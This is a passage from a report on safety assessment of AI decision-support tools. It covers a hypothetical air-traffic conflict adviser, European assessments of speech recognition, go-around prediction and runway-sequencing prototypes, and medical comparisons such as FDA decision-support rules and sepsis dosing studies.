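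The draft standard also excludes any system whose hazard analysis calls for more rigorous development than level C for aircraft software, or the equivalent for ground systems. Level C normally corresponds to Major effects, but the adviser's unsafe advice has Hazardous and Catastrophic effects. The adviser might still qualify if an independent check, built to a higher level with conventional software, reliably stopped the model's mistakes from reaching controllers. The team should settle with its authority whether the adviser qualifies before choosing a design.

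According to the presentation, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Khlaaf would object that a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. The two positions are compatible only if developers derive the thresholds from hazards. Otherwise, a model could meet a requirement for 99.9% average accuracy even if all its errors endangered aircraft.

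The other draft, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers industry in general and is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In June, ELISA's workshop slides, *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), still described the standard as a draft. Until it is published, teams can use an earlier technical report on the same subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024).

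According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions. The adviser's rule-based check would be an example of the second. An annex on "AI tool qualification" covers engineering tools, such as a language model that drafts a hazard table, rather than decision-support tools.

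### Protective design and its costs

Designers can limit the harm from a model's remaining errors, but every protection removes some useful advice or adds work. The figures below are invented, and the team would have to measure its own.

EASA's requirements for the model include monitoring its operating domain and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Simple limits can catch some of these, such as too many aircraft in the sector or an aircraft type missing from the training data. A statistical detector can look for unusual combinations. Suppose 10 of the day's 1,000 cases fall outside the operating domain, and the detector finds nine of them but also flags 5% of the others. It raises about 59 warnings a day, of which 85% are false. If the tool gives no advice after a warning, controllers lose about 50 good suggestions a day.

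**An independent rule-based check** can be much cheaper. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who recommend surrounding a weakly assured component with a strongly assured guard or a different backup system. For the adviser, conventional software could project the suggested path and compare it with every other aircraft's. If the check stops 90% of unsafe suggestions and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones, each sector loses one good suggestion a day, and the rate of unsafe suggestions on the display falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, which meets the requirement.

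However, the errors that pass the check may be the most convincing. If controllers accepted all of them, they would do no better with the adviser than without it. The team should therefore choose the wrong advice for its controller trial from the errors that the check missed.

The check is also limited by its rules. Tan distinguishes between applying a rule correctly and having a rule that captures the real requirement. For example, a rule that projects each aircraft's current path in a straight line could approve a turn towards an aircraft that is about to descend. When the data are too poor for the check to finish, the tool should block the suggestion. Tan applied this principle in an engineering test case. A computer-generated design passed all 23 automatic checks, but the decision went to an engineer where there was insufficient evidence behind favourable stress results.

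The tool can also withhold advice when the model's confidence is low. The table shows a possible trade-off without the rule-based check.

| Least confident advice withheld | Unsafe suggestions removed | Error rate of the rest | Conflicts a day without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 1 in 1,900 | 50 |
| 20% | 80% | 1 in 4,000 | 200 |
| 30% | 90% | 1 in 7,000 | 300 |

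To reach 1 in 5,000 this way, the tool would have to leave 200 to 300 conflicts a day to the controller, probably including many of the hardest. A developer could meet any error limit with a tool that hardly ever gives advice. Tan therefore proposes both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of cases that the system must answer.

**Showing that the tool is unavailable** has few drawbacks if outages are rare. A status display that reacts to every two-second gap in the data will flicker, and controllers will learn to ignore it. The tool could wait until the data have been stable for a minute before it resumes, but controllers would then lose a minute of advice after each gap. The display also needs to distinguish "no conflict found", "conflict found but no suggestion" and "tool not working", which gives a busy controller more to read.

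Returning to manual work is a protection only if controllers practise it. If they work every tenth shift without the adviser, they lose a tenth of its benefit. With the model at its limit of 1 in 5,000 and acceptance at 24%, that means about one extra unsafe instruction every 190 days across the centre. Practice in a simulator avoids this loss but takes controllers away from their sectors. Live practice should start in light traffic, with the traffic limit set for unaided work.

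### When the tool uses a general-purpose language model

Suppose a supplier offers a version of the adviser built on a general-purpose language model. It can accept spoken questions, read weather reports and explain its suggestions. These abilities make it harder to assess, because it can produce almost any text in response to almost any input. Khlaaf argues that the risk of such models cannot feasibly be evaluated without a defined operating domain, because they have too many possible uses.

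The developer can restore some limits by allowing the model to choose only from a fixed list of headings and levels, so that the rule-based check can test each choice. The check can't test a free-text explanation, which might give a controller a false reason to trust a bad turn. The model may also give different answers to the same traffic picture on different runs, so the team has to fix the settings that control this or run each test case several times.

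Using a second language model as the check offers weaker protection, because both models may make the same errors. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was high among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. If two models are each wrong in 1 of 100 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, both will be wrong in 1 of 200.

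Supplier updates can invalidate the evidence. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers may change or withdraw the tested version. The contract should guarantee a fixed version and enough notice of any change or withdrawal to rerun the 15,000 cases and, if the advice has changed noticeably, repeat the trial with controllers. A centre that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can control updates itself.

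Neither arrangement solves the problem of undisclosed training data. Developers of large models rarely disclose all of their training data, so the team can't show where the data came from, whether they cover the operating domain or whether they overlap with the test set. A model trained on the published report on the Überlingen collision might pass a test based on that collision by reproducing what the report says. The team can reduce this risk by testing with unpublished recordings made after the model's training ended, but it still can't supply the evidence about training data that EASA expects.

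### What regulators accept so far

EASA's main proposal for AI in aviation covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (training without known answers). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency will extend the framework to generative AI later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it is initially limiting how critical an AI system's function may be, and that model updates must be controlled and documented. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that AI may invent answers outside its operating domain without alerting the user.

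EASA's newer draft guidance may be somewhat more open. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm (2026)*, an unsigned essay on the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, reports that EASA brings language models into scope and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality. It also describes a proposal to lower the required assurance by one level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. The adviser's hazard table includes a Catastrophic effect, so the team should not count on that reduction.

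The FAA's roadmap for AI safety calls for an incremental approach and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A supplier would find it easier to justify a language model for a less critical task, such as drafting a shift summary that a controller checks in full. For a tool that suggests how to separate aircraft, a smaller model trained for that task is easier to justify, because the team can examine its training data and control every change.

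## Three assessments of air traffic control tools

The conflict adviser and its figures are invented, but researchers have published safety assessments of real prototypes for air traffic controllers. Three of these assessments, all from European research projects, cover a speech recogniser, a tool that predicts aborted landings, and a tool that suggests the order in which aircraft use a runway. All the assessors consulted controllers, but some learned much more than others about what controllers do when the tool is wrong.

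### Speech recognition

When controllers give a pilot an instruction by radio, they usually also enter it into the computer, so that the label beside the aircraft on the radar display shows the assigned level, heading or speed. Speech recognition can save them this work. The software turns "lufthansa two seven victor descend flight level two hundred" into a callsign and a command, then highlights that aircraft or fills in its label.

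*Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) assesses two speech recognition prototypes. The first, for en-route controllers in Madrid, recognizes speech from pilots and controllers, highlights the aircraft concerned and lists the controller's commands in a separate window. The second, for controllers handling arrivals at Vienna, recognizes speech only from the controller and fills in the labels. It accepts each value after ten seconds unless the controller rejects or corrects it. The baseline is the same work without the software, which in Vienna means entering every value with a mouse.

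The team walked through each use with operational experts and identified eight hazards. The output may be late. When either the pilot or the controller speaks, the software may fail to highlight the aircraft or highlight the wrong one. It may also miss a command, record a wrong one, or put a command in the wrong aircraft's label.

The team then looked for causes both top-down and bottom-up. For the top-down analysis, they drew a fault tree for each hazard, a diagram that traces a failure back to the events that could produce it. For example, a command could end up in the wrong label because the controller said the callsign unclearly or because the software misrecognised a clear callsign as another flight's. For the bottom-up analysis, they considered what would happen if each component failed. The recogniser relies on a forecast of the commands the controller is likely to give, and it normally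 can't recognise a command missing from that forecast. Recognition can therefore fail when radar or flight-plan data stop arriving, even if the microphone and the speech model still work.

The team set two limits on the forecast's error rate: 10%, and half the share of commands the recogniser fails to get right. For a recogniser that gets 92.5% of commands right, the second limit is 3.75%.

At a workshop, three controllers, the tool's designers and safety experts put all eight hazards in class 5, the mildest severity class, defined as "no immediate effect on safety". On this scale, a class 1 hazard may occur at most once in a billion flight hours and a class 4 hazard at most once in 1,000. Class 5 has no limit, so the team did not have to estimate how likely any of the hazards were.

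Instead, they based their requirements on what controllers needed. The software should recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands, get fewer than 2.5% wrong, and pass on a callsign within one second of the end of a transmission. It must also hide callsigns recognised with low confidence and let controllers correct its entries or switch it off.

The evidence came from two simulations with controllers.

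| Result | Madrid | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers taking part | 2 | 12 |
| Controllers' callsigns recognised | 84% | 97.8% |
| Controllers' callsigns mistaken for another | None | 0.6% |
| Pilots' callsigns recognised | 67% | Not tested |
| Complete commands recognised with the right callsign | 60% | 92.1% |

The Madrid developers showed a callsign only if the software had recognised it in full and found it in the flight plans. This prevented wrong highlights but left many aircraft unmarked. On recordings of real traffic with pilots from 29 airlines, the software recognised only 49% of pilots' callsigns. The Madrid controllers said they would prefer more highlights even if a few were wrong.

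In the Vienna simulation, each controller worked four 35-minute runs, with and without the software, in medium and heavy traffic. The total time they spent updating labels fell from 12,700 seconds to 405 with the software. Their measured workload also fell, and they felt less at risk of forgetting something important.

### Testing the speech recognition conclusion

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues conclude that speech recognition "does not increase safety risks and is, therefore, ready for industrialization". Their best evidence is the accuracy of the labels. With the software, 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) remained missing or wrong in the labels, compared with 617 of 6,320 (9.8%) when controllers used the mouse. The paper mistakenly gives the second rate as 11.6%, but the improvement is still large.

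However, a missing value and a wrong one are different hazards. In 6,400 label commands, the software entered about 150 wrong values (2.4%) and left about 330 blank (5.1%), for a combined error rate of 7.5%. Controllers corrected only about half of these errors. The wrong values are probably harder to notice than the blanks, but the paper does not divide the 219 remaining errors into the two types. If most were wrong values, controllers may have had more misleading labels with the software than without it, despite fewer errors in total.

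A wrong label does not by itself misdirect an aircraft, because the pilot follows the spoken instruction. It becomes dangerous if a person or tool relies on it later, as the conflict adviser would when using the levels and headings that controllers have already assigned. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues expect existing monitoring aids to detect when an aircraft's path does not match its label, but they acknowledge that combining speech recognition with other safety tools may need a separate assessment.

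The software met the 2.5% limit on wrong commands only when counting just the commands that appear in the labels (2.4%). The rate for all commands was 2.8%. Counting only label commands is reasonable, but the requirement does not make that distinction. It is also unclear whether the software met the one-second requirement. In Madrid, a callsign at the end of a transmission appeared after 0.9 seconds, but one at the beginning took up to 3.0 seconds. The team does not say whether it measured these times from the end of the transmission, but the controllers found the longer delay inadequate.

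The most serious hazard is probably that the software highlights the wrong aircraft when a pilot calls, and the controller gives the instruction to that aircraft. The workshop considered this little different from the existing confusion between similar callsigns, but noted that the software would reinforce the mistake. Neither simulation tested how controllers respond, because the Madrid software never highlighted a wrong aircraft and the Vienna software did not listen to pilots. The looser setting that the Madrid controllers wanted would make this hazard possible.

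The assessment therefore depends heavily on the workshop's choice of severity class. Suppose that the workshop had put this hazard in class 4 instead of class 5, that pilots called ten times per flight hour, and that the software got one callsign in 165 wrong, as it did with controllers' speech in Vienna. The hazard would then occur about once every 16 flight hours, 60 times more often than class 4 allows.

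The results support the narrower conclusion that the Vienna version reduced workload and label errors in a simulator. The team did not study long-term use, and it examined accents and background noise only as far as they happened to occur in the research setting.

### SafeOPS: predicting go-arounds

In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away to try again. Go-arounds are routine, occurring in about three of every 1,000 approaches in Europe, but they can bring the aircraft close to one that has just taken off. In the baseline operation, tower controllers learn of a go-around by seeing it or hearing the pilot's radio call, which may come tens of seconds after it starts because the crew is busy flying.

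The SafeOPS project developed a model that predicts go-arounds when the aircraft is still about four nautical miles from the runway, and designed a mark for the controller's radar display. At 140 knots, a prediction at that distance gives the controller up to about 100 seconds to prepare. Humm and Abate report how an early version of the model performed on data from two airports, where 35 of every 10,000 approaches ended in a go-around.

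| Per 10,000 approaches | Airport 1 | Airport 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds predicted | About 15 (42.8%) | 7 or 8 (21.4%) |
| Go-arounds missed | About 20 | 27 or 28 |
| Landings wrongly marked as go-arounds | About 2 | About 1 |
| Share of predictions that are correct | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Chance that an unmarked aircraft goes around | 1 in 500 | 1 in 360 |

The developers favoured precision because controllers preferred a few near-certain predictions to a probability they would have to interpret. The data also limited the model, which received weather reports only every 20 minutes and had no information from which to predict a go-around ordered by a controller.

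On average, 1 in 286 approaching aircraft goes around. At Airport 2, the rate is 1 in 360 for aircraft the tool hasn't marked, so a controller learns almost nothing from the absence of a mark.

In *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*, the same two researchers, Abate and Humm (2022), looked for hazards by changing EUROCONTROL's accident risk models. Each model is a fault tree that shows how barriers against one kind of accident can fail. If a barrier fails only when two things both go wrong, the model multiplies their probabilities, *a × b*. If either is enough, the probability of failure is *1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)*. Both formulas assume that the causes are independent.

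Abate and Humm added two causes to the runway collision model: a misleading go-around prediction, and a controller misjudging the situation because of a prediction. In the models for mid-air collision, wake turbulence and flight into terrain, they marked the existing steps that an early prediction could affect, mostly by giving controllers more time. They also sketched a new model for an aircraft running off the runway after a controller cancels its take-off.

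This shows the tool's own hazards, but adding probabilities would be difficult. The two new causes in the runway collision model are not independent, because a single wrong prediction would trigger both.

The researchers relied on controllers' judgement and did not assign severity classes or calculate likelihoods. The runway collision model lacked failure rates even for current operations. Four or five controllers (the report gives both numbers) discussed the models in two workshops, and two others answered a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7. None of them had worked with the tool, which was not developed enough for a simulation.

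**A false prediction** that an approaching aircraft will not land could lead a controller to let another aircraft cross the runway. The controllers thought this very unlikely because they are trained never to base control on an assumption. A controller might also cancel a take-off to avoid having two aircraft in the air close together. This could be dangerous even if the prediction is correct, because an aircraft that brakes at high speed may run off the runway. The controllers said they would almost always let the departure continue.

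A missed prediction could make a controller too confident that an aircraft will land. The controllers replied that they always prepare for a go-around. The two who answered the questionnaire rated the likelihood of being misled by a prediction, or by the lack of one, at 1 and 2, and the risk of distraction at 2 and 3.

The same two controllers expected modest benefits. On these questions, where 4 apparently meant no change, both gave 5 for awareness of separation problems, and they gave 5 and 6 for help in avoiding wake turbulence. With the predictions, a controller could hold back a departure when a go-around was very likely. However, one of the two thought watching the predictions might leave slightly less time for other tasks.

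Abate and Humm conclude that the benefits outweigh the risks. The controllers' knowledge of their work makes the list of hazards credible, but people can act differently from how they expect to, as Zhang and colleagues found with the Casablanca diversion.

The design may also encourage the misuse that the controllers ruled out. Abate and Humm say that controllers can treat a predicted go-around as almost certain, but they also want guidelines to state that a marked aircraft may still land. Controllers will probably come to trust the predictions despite such guidelines, because they will rarely see a false one. At Airport 2, the model makes a false prediction about once in 14,000 approaches, so a controller who handles 100 landings a shift would see one about every 140 shifts. Improving the model could also make the absence of a mark more misleading. Abate and Humm point out that if the tool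 caught more go-arounds, controllers would be more likely to assume that an unmarked aircraft was certain to land.

In *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) compared their work at the end of the project with EASA's guidance. They had not done a full system safety assessment or a security assessment, investigated the model's reliability thoroughly, or shown that the software could process live data quickly enough. They considered better data documentation the most important task for any further work.

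Beller and colleagues also report that some controllers would have been happy with a simpler tool that quickly detects a go-around once it has begun. It would give less warning but would not have to predict anything, and they expected it to be easier to introduce and get approved. They still saw advantages in prediction, based on the workshops, but did not test the two ideas against each other. Assessors who compare a prediction tool only with having no tool can miss a safer way to get most of the benefit.

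### NLR and the runway sequence

The third assessment covers the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, the tool from Kirwan and colleagues that numbers flight strips to suggest an order for using a single runway. It was built for the control tower at Alicante, in Spain. The tool uses machine learning only to predict when each aircraft will land, based on about 1,000 hours of training simulations. A conventional optimisation program then works out the order. If the tool changes the order, the affected numbers blink for ten seconds, and the new order stays unless the controller does something different.

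In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) used the assistant to try out a method developed at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). The method compares a tool with current operations in up to ten areas. They chose seven for the assistant: safety, human factors, resilience, efficiency, accountability, responsibility and liability.

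The assessors write scenarios in which ordinary variations combine, instead of starting from a list of failures. In one, the assistant moves a departure ahead of an arrival while something near the runway distracts the controller. The controller misses the change, hesitates, then clears the departure for take-off because the display shows it as next. By now the arriving aircraft is close and has to go around. An error in the predicted landing time, perhaps caused by unusual wind, would make this worse.

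In another scenario, the controller rejects the assistant's new order. The arriving aircraft may have to go around if the assistant was right, but the controller has avoided an unnecessary delay if it was wrong. Assessors can study several questions in the same scenario, such as whether the controller would notice the error and who would be liable for an accident.

Stroeve and colleagues rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, without estimating likelihoods for these scenarios. They give an area two or all three ratings if the evidence doesn't settle which one applies. If an area is unacceptable, the tool goes back for redesign. If the uncertainty is too great to decide, the assessors can improve the evidence or ask for a redesign. If every area is at least tolerable and the trade-offs are reasonable, the tool can move to the next stage, and the assessment's assumptions become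 requirements. For example, the failure rate assumed for a data link becomes the maximum for the real link.

The stages follow two nine-level scales, one for the technology and one for its readiness for users. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, and levels 4 to 6 cover demonstrations of increasing realism. Full-scale testing begins at level 7, regulatory approval mostly concerns level 8, and level 9 is monitored use in service. A tool should advance on both scales together, so one with a working algorithm but an untested display should not move on.

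At level 4, the developers compared the assistant's sequences with controllers' own and asked for reactions to the display. The evidence was so limited that safety and human factors could each have been anything from acceptable to unacceptable. As the design matured, they added a one-day hazard workshop, a review against 95 human factors requirements, and eight sessions with controllers in a realistic tower simulator. The assessors could then rule out an unacceptable rating for safety, human factors, resilience and accountability, but could not tell whether these areas were acceptable or only tolerable. Responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable, partly because a controller who followed bad advice could be held liable.

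Controllers liked the explanations and found the assistant useful for noticing problems early. But explanations sometimes came too late, and controllers found some sequences too cautious. Adapting the advice to each controller's style might fix the second problem, but Stroeve and colleagues warn that it could reduce the safety benefit and increase liability. They would have been less likely to notice these risks if they had assessed only efficiency.

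The simulations did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it is not known how often controllers would catch it. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding wrong advice to the simulations, testing the landing predictions on real traffic and unusual conditions, and using computer models to estimate the probability of a runway incursion. They describe the ratings as illustrative and have not compared their method with others. Its main advantage so far is that it shows uncertainty that a single severity class would have hidden.

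### Comparing the assessments

| | Speech recognition | SafeOPS | Sequence assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assessors treat the tool as purely additive? | Largely; if it fails, controllers work as they do today | Partly; missed predictions leave things as they are, but false ones add hazards | No; they considered overreliance and loss of skill |
| Did they measure controllers' behaviour? | Yes, including errors left in labels | No | Yes, but not with deliberately wrong advice |
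| What depended on judgement? | The severity of every hazard | Nearly all conclusions about safety | Most of the ratings |
| What would a regulator still ask for? | Tests of wrong highlights and long-term use | A full safety assessment and a trial with controllers | Planted errors and tests on real traffic |

Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues recognised that controllers would come to expect the software to work, which weakens their argument that a failure only returns controllers to today's way of working. Stroeve and colleagues dealt with this more directly by recommending that controllers take refresher training and occasionally do their regular work without the assistant.

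Only the Vienna simulation provides anything like a wrong-advice acceptance rate. The software left about 480 commands blank or wrong, and 219 errors remained, so controllers left roughly 46% of its failures uncorrected. The conflict adviser's team could not use this figure, because leaving a label wrong is much less serious than turning an aircraft the wrong way, and many of the errors were blanks. It could not copy the method either, because the adviser, unlike the speech software, makes too few natural mistakes to study in a few hours.

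The speech software and the sequence assistant both treat ten seconds of silence as acceptance. This saves effort when the tool is right, but it also means that a distracted controller accepts the tool's mistakes by default. Neither assessment compares the tool with a version that requires confirmation, so the developers can't say how much safety they gave up to save time. A regulator could reasonably ask for that comparison.

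### What has happened to the tools

In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that AI-based systems were not yet in operational use in air traffic control rooms or cockpits, except for uses that are not safety-critical, such as weather prediction. This suggests that neither the speech recognition prototypes nor SafeOPS had entered service by then. The prototypes' assessors had called the technology ready for industrial development nearly three years earlier. SafeOPS ended as exploratory research in 2022, with the safety assessment and live-data work still to do.

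The sequence assistant is not in operation at Alicante. Its developers and managers accepted the recommended design changes, but Stroeve and colleagues concluded that it had not yet reached level 6 and could not move to level 7, testing in an operational environment.

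## How medicine, nuclear plants and remotely operated ships do it

An en-route air traffic controller may have half a minute to judge a suggestion, and a mistake can kill hundreds of people at once, whereas a radiologist can usually look at an image again and a mistake harms one patient, perhaps years later. These differences affect how far an assessment can rely on the operator to catch the tool's errors, and what evidence researchers can collect. Medicine has the most published evidence, including a large randomised trial of a kind that researchers could hardly run in air traffic control.

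### Risk management for medical devices and health software

Manufacturers of medical devices generally follow ISO 14971, an international standard whose third edition dates from 2019. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a wrong dose recommendation. A "hazardous situation" is one in which somebody is exposed to that source, for example when a nurse starts the wrong infusion. What the FAA calls a hazard is often closer to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers commonly split the probability of harm into two parts:

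*probability of harm = P1 × P2*

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose one dose recommendation in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, doctors follow one in five of those, and one in ten of the affected patients suffers serious harm. P1 is 1 in 5,000, and serious harm follows one recommendation in 50,000. P1 includes the wrong-advice acceptance rate, here one in five, so the manufacturer needs the same kind of trial as the conflict adviser's team.

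ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to reduce risks in a fixed order. They first try to make the design inherently safer, then add protective measures, and use warnings and training last. A label telling doctors to check every dose is therefore the weakest kind of measure. If a risk is still too high and nothing more is practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it. Under the FAA's rules, by contrast, a high-risk change can't go ahead at all. Weighing benefit against risk makes sense when the patient who bears the risk also stands to benefit, but the argument is weaker for a tool that mainly saves staff time.

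England has two further standards for health software, including software that is not a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that puts it into use. Both require a clinical safety officer (a registered clinician trained in risk management), a hazard log and a safety case. DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2 date from 2018. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so a team should check which versions are in force before it plans its documents.

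The example severity scale in the English guidance puts the death of one patient in the second most severe class and reserves "catastrophic" for harm to several patients. The FAA puts any fatal accident in its most severe class, so a team can't reuse ratings from one scale on the other.

Hospitals need their own assessment because a tool that worked elsewhere may not work for their patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography software in the National Health Service. The software did well on 115,973 old mammograms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and the new data differed enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that a sepsis warning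 model already used in many US hospitals caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

### The US test of independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

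- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information such as test results, diagnoses and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not issue a specific directive.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

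To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also show when patient data are missing or unexpected. In one of the agency's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The doctor has plenty of time, but the software is still a device because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, its data or the variables that most influenced the result.

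Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however good its documentation is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA argues that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a tool that predicts future heart problems from a few ordinary measurements, but it does intend to regulate the same tool if it predicts problems in the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device.

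The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The agency's examples put a 24-hour prediction on one side of the line and a 90-day prediction on the other, which leaves a wide gap. If the conflict adviser were a medical tool, it would not be a borderline case, because it analyses radar signals and supports urgent decisions.

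A tool that fails the test can still be sold if its developer meets the requirements for medical devices. Passing is only modest evidence of safety, because the test mainly concerns whether clinicians are able to review the advice, and busy clinicians may not do so. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability tests. Showing the basis for advice can also make wrong advice more convincing, as the dermatology study with cited sources suggested.

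### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they often disagree about the doses. The AI Clinician is a research tool that recommends doses of both. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how its developers split the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks. For each block, the tool assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment.

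The tool was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. This score did not identify any particular dose as dangerous. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) therefore used the AMLAS method to define four hazards from expert opinion and earlier research. They then checked how often doctors and the tool chose each one.

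| Hazard | When it applies (pressures in mm Hg) | How often doctors did it in those conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving low blood pressure untreated | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 54% of 29,089 decisions |
| Giving the maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Giving no fluids to a patient who probably lacks them | Mean blood pressure up to 55 and central venous pressure up to 5 | 54% of 661 |
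| Giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who probably has too much | Normal blood pressure, over 10 litres accumulated, central venous pressure at least 15 | 37% of 9,409 |

Some of the decisions behind the doctors' alarming figures were probably deliberate. Doctors may tolerate low blood pressure in a patient who is otherwise fairly well, and some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high pressure. The records also included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. These cases make the human baseline look worse than it was, and the tool learned from the same records.

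The researchers then retrained the tool with a 30-point penalty for each decision that matched a hazard. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original tool would have made 20,079, and the retrained tool 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. The original tool did better than the doctors on three hazards. The difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant.

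A 12% reduction is small for hazards that the researchers had defined in advance. The penalty discouraged dangerous doses but did not forbid them. Since the definitions use recorded measurements, a conventional rule could flag all 18,929 dangerous doses, like the rule-based check on the conflict adviser. It would also flag some justified treatments, so asking the doctor to confirm the dose might work better than blocking it.

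Many decision points came from the same patients, so the differences look more certain than they are. Festor and colleagues estimated that the retrained tool's policy was worth 90 points, compared with 99.5 for the original and about zero for the doctors. The drop from 99.5 to 90 is expected because the new score includes penalties, so it does not show that treatment got worse. The values are estimates from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way, so even the high ones don't show that patients would have lived longer with the tool.

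Such estimates are weakest where the tool recommends something doctors rarely did. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers' reply to earlier safety concerns, says they limited the tool to relatively common decisions. More than two-thirds of its suggestions were actions that doctors took at least 5% of the time. The records contain fewer comparable cases for the rest.

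The assessment did not cover hospital use or how doctors respond to the advice. Research on AI for sepsis treatment more generally still relies mostly on old records, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

### What doctors do with unsafe doses

Members of the same team later studied how doctors respond to AI advice, using a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six patients each. The doctors chose doses, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients.

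The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%). They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe recommendations, they either said they would stop them or asked for a senior colleague's opinion. These are good results, but the doctors were under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The recommendations were also wrong far more often than they should be in a working tool.

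Doctors who were willing to stop the advice could still be influenced by it. The researchers also measured how far doctors moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A safety assessment of a dosing tool should therefore measure the dose doctors finally choose, as well as whether they object to the recommendation.

Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the chart or monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had time for an independent review but apparently didn't go back to the evidence. They may not have needed to, since they had already examined the patient and chosen a dose. A doctor who sees the advice first would not have their own choice of dose to compare it with.

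Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, found in one comparison that doctors made better decisions with a simple recommendation than with less prescriptive advice that left more of the reasoning to them. Their tool improved on doctors' past decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They showed its advice on six complex decisions to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw less prescriptive advice. Following every recommendation would have given only 31.8%. Developers who replace a recommendation with less prescriptive advice to satisfy a regulator should test whether decisions improve.

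### The Swedish screening trial

In traditional breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

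This reduced the reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves an average of about 1.12, so only one radiologist read the scans of roughly seven women in eight. The software therefore removed some human control as well as adding to it. If it gave a cancer a low score, there was no second radiologist who might have caught the cancer, and the score could also have reassured the remaining one.

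*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
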